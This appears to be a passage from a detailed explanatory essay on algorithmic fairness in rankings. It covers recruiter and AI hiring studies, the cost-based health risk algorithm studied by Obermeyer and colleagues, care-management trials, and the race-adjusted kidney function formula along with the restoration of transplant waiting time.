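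How well each group did depended on how strongly participants favoured candidates at the top of the list. In the conditions with weak position bias, the disparity was 0.04 when the order favoured Europeans and zero when it favoured non-Europeans. Participants who considered the whole list chose almost evenly between the groups, whatever the order. This is the best experimental support for changing the selection process around the ranking, but the researchers sorted the conditions by what participants actually chose, so the conditions may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of job.

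The study also included half-hour interviews with 12 people who had recruited for between a handful and more than 1,000 vacancies. They worked through three of the jobs while thinking aloud. Most read from the top down, and some used the first strong candidate they found as a standard for judging the rest. Four said neither the ranking nor a candidate's background would affect their choice. Five stressed how much a high ranking helps a candidate when time is short, and one said the first person who met the requirements "would be okay, especially under time pressure".

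The recruiters had several reasons for passing over foreign candidates that were unrelated to the order of the list. Four looked for people who already lived near the job, one of them because relocation is risky and costly. Others wondered whether a newcomer would speak the language or know the local regulations. One assumed that people from poorer countries would work harder for less money, which might get a migrant hired but on bad terms. Most also wrongly thought the list was sorted by years of experience or matching skills. A recruiter who believes this may stop reading early because she expects the people further down to be less experienced.

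### A real platform in Denmark

Recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, choose whether to look at the candidates an AI system recommends for a vacancy. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses this choice to compare recruiters working alone, the AI's recommendations alone, and the two together. The data cover 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times. The AI had no fairness constraint, so the study doesn't test fair ranking, but it does show how much recruiters change an AI's list.

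Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of being picked by men's chance, counting everyone whose CV was available in the database. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio of 0.8 means a woman's chance was 20% lower than a man's. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.699. It was 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the recommendations and searched on their own, and 0.854 for those who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people.

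Women's share grew as recruiters examined candidates more closely. Among recruiters working alone, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs that appeared on their screens and 0.813 for the people they contacted, so a woman whose CV appeared was roughly 18% more likely than a man to be contacted. Much of the imbalance must have arisen earlier, when the search engine, the recruiter's search terms or the available candidates determined whose CVs came up.

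It is unclear why closer reading helped women, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be aiming for a varied shortlist, consciously or not. Recruiters may also recognise relevant experience that a search or a matching score undervalues. The AI may have learned from older records made when recruiters could still see names and photos.

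Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are "more than the sum" of their parts. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recruiters improved on the AI's list. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters looked at them, compared with 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. Differences between the jobs could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854. A proper test would randomize which recruiters see the recommendations.

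A ratio below 1 can also arise without discrimination. If companies advertise many jobs for electricians and few women are electricians, a fair recruiter will contact more men. But men also had a higher chance of contact within 74 of the 87 job categories. Among people whose CVs the system classed as electricians, a woman's chance was 59% of a man's, and even in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's, it was 73%. In executive management, women were 39% more likely than men to be contacted. These categories are broad, so differences in qualifications could explain some of the gaps.

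More balanced lists did not seem to hurt recruiters. Lists closer to parity drew very slightly more positive replies from candidates, but the relationship was too weak to matter in practice.

### How people respond to biased advice

The Jobindex results suggest that a person who reviews an AI's list can correct some of its bias, but two experiments give less reason for confidence. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 Americans had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were White men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who paid attention therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

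For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations chose a White majority 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the White men, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two qualified men. The researchers also tested milder bias, based on how three real language models had ranked CVs. Participants then chose a White majority 75% of the time if the advice favoured White men and 25% of the time if it favoured the others. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often moved towards them. In an exploratory analysis, experience of hiring made no clear difference.

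People follow a machine less blindly than the 90% figure suggests. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the advice to break the tie. The experiment doesn't show that they would have followed it when another candidate was clearly better. But candidates for a shortlist are often hard to tell apart, and a consistent bias in close cases can exclude many members of one group.

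Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before screening seemed to make participants' choices about 13% less stereotyped. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result justifies running a larger trial but not yet buying the training.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They had 528 members of the public complete tasks, such as adding up numbers, and trained AI models to predict how well each person did. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these people. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had done more sums.

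One group of professionals had no AI. Another had a "generic" AI that used sex and nationality, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. A third had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both kinds of advice equally, but not very much. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the overall result. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not remove the existing bias by nationality, because the professionals could still act on a preference that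 its advice did not support.

The designs of the two experiments partly explain why people followed the advice much more closely in one than in the other. Gaudeul and colleagues used applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose. Wilson and colleagues gave participants little information besides the recommendation. Another experiment, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, suggests that the quality of the AI matters too. According to Kaya and Bogers, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

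EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, concludes from the Italian and German results that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. That is reasonable for people who approve or reject an AI's suggestion. But the Jobindex recruiters could run their own searches, contacted about 23 people per job instead of choosing between two, and couldn't see anyone's name or sex. Oversight may work better when reviewers can look beyond the AI's list and have less information to discriminate on, but no experiment has yet tested these conditions separately.

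These findings give some support to correcting the algorithm. If reviewers pass on much of an AI's bias, a less biased AI will lead to less biased choices. Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews with 13 of the professionals they studied suggest that the institution also matters. When the professionals' own view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which only their employers could give them.

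### Stand-ins for recruiters, and the missing hires

The experiments by Sühr, Fabris and Wilson and their colleagues used people paid to do small online tasks, who don't have to work with whoever they choose and won't be blamed by a manager for a bad hire. Fabris and colleagues point out that these participants may rely too heavily on keywords because they don't know the jobs. Real recruiters are also under more pressure to find someone who will "fit in", which can mean someone like the existing staff. Online participants could therefore show less prejudice than real employers, especially if they guess what the researchers are studying. This may be why a foreign name alone didn't hurt candidates' chances in the European experiment, while African-American-sounding names did in the Boston and Chicago experiment.

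The experiments could overstate position bias, because professional recruiters read further down a list than most people do. At Jobindex, recruiters saw an average of 106 CVs per job, whereas participants in the experiments saw 5, 10 or 20. A recruiter who routinely looks at 100 people may not care whether someone is second or sixth, although she may never reach number 150. The study of Italian and German professionals suggests that advice affects experienced people, but they compared pairs of candidates, so the study can't show how they would treat a ranked list.

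None of these studies recorded a real hire. Jobindex usually doesn't learn whom its clients employ. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the American screening experiment, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are "almost impossible" to get because of privacy and sensitivity. But researchers can sometimes follow applicants further. In two experiments described in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from their CVs. These experiments measured the finalists' quality, not the fairness of the list, but researchers could use the same approach to compare groups.

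A trial that measured how fair ranking affects hiring would have to be large. Suppose women get 40% of the jobs filled through a platform and a new ranking would raise this to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 9,500 hires under each ranking. LinkedIn's test, with hundreds of thousands of users, was probably big enough. A single employer almost never hires enough people, so the evidence will have to come from large platforms whose clients agree to report whom they hired.

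## Does the score measure what matters, and does the service help?

An engineer who corrects a ranking usually starts with scores from another model. FA\*IR and Det-Greedy change how the groups are interleaved but keep each group's members in score order, and proportional exposure rules rely on the scores even more. If the scores measure the wrong thing, the corrected ranking still allocates places by the wrong standard. The best-documented case comes from American health care.

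### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to pick patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with their family doctor. Tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates.

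Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later medical records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. The records came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, all insured. The software scored each patient once a year. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. It also referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their family doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

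Although the software did not use race, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The cause was the target variable. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the manufacturer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so anyone who compared the predictions only with actual costs would have found little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients.

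Several things keep that spending down. Even with insurance, poorer patients can struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Patients' relationships with their doctors also matter. In a trial in Oakland, Black patients took up more recommended preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

Two hypothetical women, Ruth, who is White, and Helen, who is Black, have equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure and kidney disease. Ruth has a car and a flexible job. Helen has neither, so she misses appointments, goes without some of her medicine and twice ends up in the emergency department.

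| Yearly cost | Ruth | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | $1,200 | $400 |
| Specialists | $1,800 | $0 |
| Medicines | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| Planned day surgery | $3,000 | $0 |
| Emergency visits | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $9,000 | $7,200 |

If the programme has one place left and selects patients using a perfect prediction of total cost, Ruth gets it. If the target were the number of chronic conditions, the two women would tie. If it were the cost of emergency and hospital care, which these programmes mainly try to prevent, Helen would come first.

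### What a fairness constraint would have done

Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the hospital's yearly records and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so by headcount they were already over-represented. Det-Greedy, set up as LinkedIn used it, would take 11.9% as its target and enforce it as both a minimum and a maximum. Among the roughly 3,000 records above the threshold, it would cut the number belonging to Black patients from about 530 to about 360. FA\*IR sets only a minimum, so with the same target it would change nothing.

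A rule that made exposure proportional to relevance would help only slightly. Black patients' actual costs were on average 12% higher than White patients', so a rule based on cost would give them about 12% more exposure each, even though they had 58% more chronic conditions.

An engineer who already knew about the problem could set a higher target, such as 30%. The algorithm would then admit the Black patients with the highest predicted costs. Helen could still lose out to a Black patient who was less ill but saw more specialists.

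### Changing the target

To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

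| Target variable | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Emergency and hospital cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share, to 26.7%. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, but that is a loss only if finding them is the aim. The new share was still well below the 46.5% reached in the simulation. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can know in advance, and it only replaced White patients with Black patients, never the reverse. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

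The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same data and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is the best result in health care for the technical position, and it came from changing the score without adding a fairness constraint.

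The 84% describes scores, though, and the study did not follow patients to see whether the new index changed who got help. A new target would also not address the reasons Helen sees so few doctors. It might not fully capture her illness either, because a chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) notes that doctors diagnose thyroid and breast cancer more often in affluent communities, partly because they look for these cancers more there. A model trained on those diagnoses could direct still more screening to people who already get plenty. Measures of health can carry other biases too, as a race-adjusted formula for kidney function did in American transplant care.

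The new target also did not add places, so patients were still competing for them. Paulus and Kent point out that this conflict arises only when a prediction is used to ration something. When a doctor uses a risk score to help a patient choose between two treatments, both want the score to be accurate, but every patient wants a high score when it determines who gets a scarce place.

Finally, the hospital's doctors and administrators strongly influenced who joined. Only 1.3% of the yearly records led to enrolment, although 3% were above the automatic threshold, so most of the patients the software picked never took part. The enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs. If the hospital had enrolled the same number strictly by predicted cost, that group would have accounted for 10%.

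This discretion made little difference to the racial balance. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from each score band. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their own test (P = 0.83) gives no evidence that the difference was more than chance. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

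In 2019, the researchers and the manufacturer were planning to build better health measures into a future version of the software. Eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, report that care programmes in Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, still typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted use of hospitals and emergency departments.

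### Does the extra care work?

Health systems that rank patients by need assume that the neediest will benefit most from the service. Researchers can test this assumption only by comparing people who receive the service with similar people who don't.

The Camden Coalition, a health organisation in New Jersey, ran one of the most admired American programmes. It used daily hospital data to find the few people admitted very often, a practice called "hotspotting". Those eligible made up less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. After they left hospital, a team of nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

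*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested the programme by randomly assigning 800 patients to it or to usual care. Patients in the programme got an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. Within 180 days, 62.3% of them were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of those who received usual care. The result rules out a reduction of more than about six percentage points, but not a smaller one.

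Without a control group, the programme would have looked very successful. Patients in it were 38 percentage points less likely to enter hospital in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but the control group improved by a similar amount. The Coalition enrolled people during an exceptionally bad period, and many would have improved anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. When the researchers instead used the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, admissions appeared to rise by 29 points.

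Poor delivery might have explained the result. The team aimed to visit each patient within five days of discharge and get them to a doctor within seven, but met both goals for only 28% of patients. *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined the insurance records of the 561 participants on Medicaid. The programme had largely succeeded in connecting these patients with care, raising the share who saw a doctor or nurse at an outpatient office within two weeks from 27% to 42%, but the care was not enough to have a detectable effect on readmissions or emergency visits. The Coalition's founder, Jeffrey Brenner, blamed the lack of housing and other support, saying "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially." The programme has since added housing and legal services, according to *Case Management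 Program Highlights Challenges of Working With High Need Populations*.

The value of a fair ranking depends on results like these. In a programme with 100 places, a corrected score might raise the number of Black patients from 18 to 47, as in the simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues. If the programme prevented readmission for one patient in five, the 29 extra places would prevent about six readmissions among Black patients. With the largest effect compatible with the Camden trial, they would prevent fewer than two, and with the trial's best estimate they would prevent none. The places might still be worth something, since Camden's patients were more likely to receive food assistance and the trial did not measure whether they valued the visits.

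Such programmes may still work outside Camden. The Camden patients were unusually ill and poor, and half had not finished high school. Sheth and colleagues cite randomised trials in suburban California, rural Tennessee and urban Philadelphia that found large reductions in hospital and emergency visits, and several others that found little or no reduction. Longer support may also help more. The *Hotspotters Project*, a trial that has not yet reported results, will test 12 months of support, compared with about three in Camden.

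### Ranking by benefit

These mixed results suggest another target variable. If some patients respond to a service and others don't, a health system could rank patients by how much each is likely to gain from it.

In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023), Yang, Wiest and colleagues looked for such patients in the Camden data. They modelled how likely each patient was to take part fully and compared the two arms of the trial among the most likely 20%. In this subgroup, 19% of patients in the programme returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31% of the controls. The difference over 180 days, the trial's original measure, was not statistically significant. The subgroup had only 156 people, several of the researchers worked for the Coalition, and they planned the analysis after the first results were known. The findings are therefore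 a reason for another trial rather than evidence that the programme works.

Ranking by benefit could also harm the worst-off. About 10% of all the trial's patients were homeless, compared with 4% of those most likely to engage, and nobody in the second group had a recent arrest. A health system that ranked people by likely engagement would therefore pass over many of those with the hardest lives.

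Sheth and colleagues put ranking by benefit into practice in a Washington State study of 9,266 Medicaid patients with a high predicted risk of emergency or hospital visits. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while the other switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce their visits. The two methods agreed on only about a fifth of the patients in the top third. Ranking by benefit favoured people with newer illnesses, denied prescriptions or a recent loss of food security, while ranking by risk favoured people with many long-standing conditions.

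Clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months, about half the expected number. That is a very large effect for a change in the order of a phone list, and there are reasons to doubt its size. The clinics were not chosen at random, and all but one of the researchers worked for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and developed the new ranking. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Staff engaged 31% of the patients, and visits in that group fell by 208 per 1,000 patient-months. If only those patients benefited, the average reduction across all patients should have been about 64, not 92. Calls and messages might have helped some of the other patients, but the clinics might also have differed in some way that the researchers missed.

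The study reports similar effects across racial groups. The estimated reduction was 65 visits for Black patients, 82 for Hispanic patients and 106 for White patients, but the margins of error are too wide to establish whether these differences are real.

### When does a score justify a place in the list?

In hiring, the relevance score is supposed to stand for merit. Asia Biega, who co-wrote *Equity of Attention*, later examined this assumption with two colleagues in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023). They propose five conditions that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to share out exposure:

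- **Credibility:** the scores put people, and groups, in the same order as their true worthiness.
- **Consistency:** the scores settle down as the system collects more data.
- **Stability:** similar inputs or models give similar scores.
- **Comparability:** the scores are in proportion to worthiness, so that someone who scores twice as high is twice as worthy.
- **Availability:** the spread of scores across people matches the spread of worthiness.

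A score can be good enough for sorting and still be unfit for a proportional rule. Suppose two accountants deserve 0.80 and 0.78, and a model gives them 0.90 and 0.30. The order is right, but a proportional rule would give the first accountant three times as much exposure as the second.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether scores inferred from simulated clicks met the conditions. The scores met some, including credibility, but not availability, which led to small but statistically significant errors in measured fairness. The researchers had to treat the relevance labels in their data as the truth about worthiness, so the test covers errors in estimating the labels but not the more basic possibility that the labels are wrong, as they were for Helen.

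They also ask whom a high place in the ranking is supposed to benefit. An employer benefits from seeing qualified people who will stay for years, while a job seeker benefits from being seen by employers likely to hire her. These interests can require different rankings, and we can't tell from the records whose interest should count.

### Do hiring scores predict good work?

There is little public evidence that commercial screening tools predict job performance, as Narayanan pointed out. A high pymetrics score meant only that an applicant resembled the client's current staff, whether or not those staff were good at their jobs. The AI interviews in *Better Together* produced finalists who impressed later interviewers, but those interviewers were also only predicting how well the finalists would do the job.

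An employer can test a tool by scoring applicants, hiding the scores from whoever makes the hiring decision, and comparing the scores a year later with how well the new employees work. The employer learns nothing about the people it turned down unless it hires some low scorers on purpose. It also needs results from many employees. If it checks 50 people and finds a correlation of 0.3 between score and performance, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from a useless 0.02 or so to an excellent 0.53. If only ten of the 50 are women, the employer can learn almost nothing about whether the score works equally well for them.

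If scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker only about 60% of the time. When two applicants have nearly equal scores, the chance is close to 50%. This strengthens the case for a fairness constraint in one respect, because an employer loses very little expected performance by swapping them.

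A place in a care management programme that doesn't work is worth little, however fairly a hospital allocates it, but a job is worth having even if the employer filled it using a useless score. A fairness constraint in hiring can therefore still move something valuable from one group to another. With a useless score, though, the employer would in effect be choosing at random within quotas while telling rejected applicants that they were less suitable.

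### Where the institution's choice comes in

Defenders of technical fixes can fairly say that much of this work is technical. Data scientists found the bias in the cost-based software, tested other targets and built the index that removed most of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such biases "are fixable" if the people choosing the target understand the field. Measuring whether a score predicts good work, or whether a programme keeps people out of hospital, is also technical work.

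But the hospital could not determine from the data which target to adopt. Obermeyer and colleagues say that total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions could each be justified, and Black patients' share of the top group ranged from 14% to 27% depending on the choice. An index that combines health and cost also needs a weight for each, and a hospital that gives more weight to cost will favour Ruth. Ranking by benefit requires similar decisions, such as whose benefit counts and for how long. British transplant officials, for instance, count the benefit of a new liver over five years.

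Money often shapes these choices. Predicting cost suited programmes that existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Waymark is funded from the savings that health plans make when patients go to hospital less, and it defines benefit in its model as fewer emergency and hospital visits. A patient therefore ranks low if the programme would make them less lonely or less breathless but they would go to hospital just as often. Waymark's engineers could train a model on breathlessness instead if a health plan would pay for the result.

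## Who gets onto the list, and can lost time be given back?

A better score helps only the people it ranks. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients with kidney failure, all equally suited to a transplant, hospitals register 200 of the White patients and 174 of the Black patients on the waiting list. Patients on the list are then treated alike, and 36% of those registered from each group receive a kidney. As a result, 72 White patients and 63 Black patients get transplants, but someone who audited only the list would find nothing wrong.

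The gap in registration is realistic. Clark-Cutaia, Menon and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum* that Black Americans who started dialysis between 2015 and 2020 joined the list at a 13% lower rate than comparable White patients.

Kidney transplantation is also a rare test of whether an institution can undo past unfairness in a ranking. The national transplant network records the date each candidate's waiting time began, so it can change that date.

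### How a race adjustment delayed Black patients

A candidate's place in a kidney match run depends largely on waiting time. An adult's waiting time can start when they begin dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, or when their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is 20 or less. The eGFR approximates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute. This is hard to measure directly, so laboratories calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product.

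From 1999, the standard formulas also used race. Laboratories multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.21 under the first widely used formula and by 1.159 under its successor, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The developers had found higher average creatinine in Black participants and attributed it to greater muscle mass.

Suppose a Black man's eGFR, before any adjustment, has just fallen to 20. The table gives the effect of each multiplier on him.

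| | No adjustment | Multiplied by 1.159 | Multiplied by 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR on his laboratory report today | 20 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| Unadjusted eGFR at which he qualifies | 20 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Delay if he loses 2 points a year | none | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Delay if he loses 4 points a year | none | 0.7 years | 0.9 years |

The wait for a kidney averages three to five years, so a delay of 1.4 years is a serious loss. His doctor could also conclude from the higher number that he didn't yet need a specialist.

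Kidney doctors disagreed about whether to drop the adjustment, and each side accused the other of bad science (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 2026). Some saw the removal of race as a concession to campaigners. Others thought it unscientific to divide everyone into Black and not Black, with no regard for ancestry or social circumstances. Even if the average difference in creatinine was real, the multiplier gave the same correction to a slight Black woman and a muscular Black man. In 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how other specialties have since moved away from race-based tools.

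### Two repairs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy, banned race-based eGFR formulas for its purposes from 27 July 2022. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the change with the two years after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients' share of new registrations | 29.3% | 30.1% |
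| Black candidates who registered before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| Black patients' share of kidney transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Black recipients who got a kidney before starting dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Black candidates' chance of a deceased donor's kidney within a year | 23.7% | 26.9% |

Every figure moved slightly in the intended direction. The last row compares people who registered in the year before the change with those who registered in the year after. White candidates' chance also rose over that period, from 20.6% to 21.8%. Deaths on the waiting list fell for Black candidates, but also for every other group.

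The new formula did not correct the dates of Black candidates whose waiting time had already started late. OPTN first proposed making those corrections optional for hospitals, according to its summary of *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022). The final rule, in force from 5 January 2023, made them compulsory. Each hospital had a year to tell its candidates about the rule and search for old test results. If a Black candidate's reported eGFR had been above 20 but would have been 20 or less without the adjustment, the hospital had to apply for a correction. OPTN then moved the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that test. Because these corrections began less than six months after the new formula was introduced, Li's figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

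The 2022 change takes race out of the calculation, while the 2023 rule applies only to candidates whom hospitals have registered as Black. People who object to any use of race in medicine can more easily support the 2022 change. But OPTN needed to use race in 2023 to identify the patients whom the old formula had held back.

The restored time can also exceed the delay caused by the multiplier alone. Suppose the man in the example had a test when his unadjusted eGFR was 19, which was reported as 22, but no hospital registered him until he started dialysis four years later. Even with the inflated number, he would have qualified within about ten months of the test, but the rule credits him with all four years. A White patient with the same test result and the same late registration gets no credit for those years, because waiting time based on eGFR normally starts no earlier than registration.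 The rule in effect treats the Black patient as if a hospital would have registered him promptly had his report been right. That is generous, but the inflated number may be why nobody referred him.

### What the restored time achieved

*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) found that 13,528 patients gained waiting time in the first year. The median gain was 1.7 years. A quarter of the corrected registrations gained 2.9 years or more, and one gained 21 years.

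Khazanchi and colleagues published the fullest evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive reports that they studied 181,314 adults waiting for a kidney, of whom 56,344 were Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, again with a median gain of 1.7 years. The researchers projected the pre-rule trend in transplants forward and measured how far the actual rate departed from it. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the rule took effect, with a margin of error from 3.5 to 7.0.

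The rate then fell by about 0.1 per 1,000 listings each month. At that pace, more than half of the initial rise would have disappeared by June 2025. But the rate for other candidates fell equally fast, so Black candidates kept most of their gain relative to everyone else. The parallel fall suggests a common cause, such as a list that grew faster than the supply of kidneys. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund, a patients' charity, gives another reason for the plateau, which is that a hospital can restore a patient's lost waiting time only once.

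Other candidates did not lose a detectable number of transplants. If every extra kidney for a Black candidate would otherwise have gone to another candidate, the others, who outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. The estimated loss was 0.6, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7. A growing supply of kidneys probably helped. By Li's count, the United States performed 11% more kidney transplants in the two years from July 2022 than in the two years before, with increases of 18% for Black patients and 4% for White patients. Some patients still lost places in match runs to people whose time was restored.

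The rule was not randomly assigned, so another change in early 2023 could have contributed to the rise. A separate analysis by Lyden, Miller and colleagues, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, makes this less likely. It compared Black candidates with others who had similar characteristics and had waited equally long, and the rate of transplants from deceased donors rose only for the Black candidates. Deaths on the list did not differ between the groups, but the analysis covered only the first 14 months after the rule began, when most people with restored time were still waiting.

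### The patients without paperwork

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any time back, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Of those who did, 7,484 had a transplant during the study period. Some of the rest had lost no time because they first learned of their kidney disease when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier tests for the multiplier to distort. Others had lost time but could not prove it.

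Obayemi and colleagues examined this problem at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. OPTN listed 274 people there who might benefit.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result in the hospital's records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a total of 298 years of waiting time, a mean of 2.7 years each. The median was 1.7 years, the same as the national median. One passage of the paper swaps the mean and the median. By July 2024, 27 of the patients had received a kidney.

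Nobody knows how many of the 104 would have qualified with complete records. Under the 1.159 multiplier, the test that counts as proof must have been taken while the patient's unadjusted eGFR was between 17.3 and 20. A patient who loses 2 points a year spends about 16 months in that range, and one who loses 4 points spends about eight. A patient who had no blood test in those months, or had one at a clinic whose files the hospital can't see, gets no time back, so the rule works best for people who already had regular care. Some clinics have also reportedly erased their old race-based results.

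Jesse Schold, who studies transplant disparities at the University of Colorado, similarly found that 32% of Black candidates' listings had gained time in the first year, with wide variation between hospitals (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*). Schold suspects that richer patients had better records. The Chicago data don't confirm this, since patients who gained time had similar insurance, education and neighbourhoods to those who didn't, although only a large difference would show up among 274 people. The hospital's effort may matter more. Obayemi and colleagues cite two other centres where 26% and 54% of patients gained time, and note that some centres asked patients and their family doctors to look for old results while most searched only their own files.

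By January 2024, all 230 kidney programmes had certified that they had submitted every correction they owed, but OPTN tightened the rule in September 2025. Some hospitals may not have been telling candidates whether they qualified (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Each hospital must now write down which sources it will search, record what it finds and tell every candidate the result. Candidates who registered from January 2024 onwards were due these notices by 11 September 2026.

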